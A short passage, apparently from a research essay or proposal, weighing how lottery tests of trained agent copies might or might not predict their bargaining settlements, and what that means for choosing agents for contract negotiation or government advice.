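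The results could well differ by stage. If the trained copies settle where the theory predicts when the odds are stated, but not when they have to judge the odds in a crisis, lottery tests would help in choosing an agent to negotiate contracts with known probabilities but would be of little use in choosing one to advise a government. If the copies differ in lotteries but accept the same settlements even when the odds are stated, there would be no good reason to include a lottery premium in the bargaining model.
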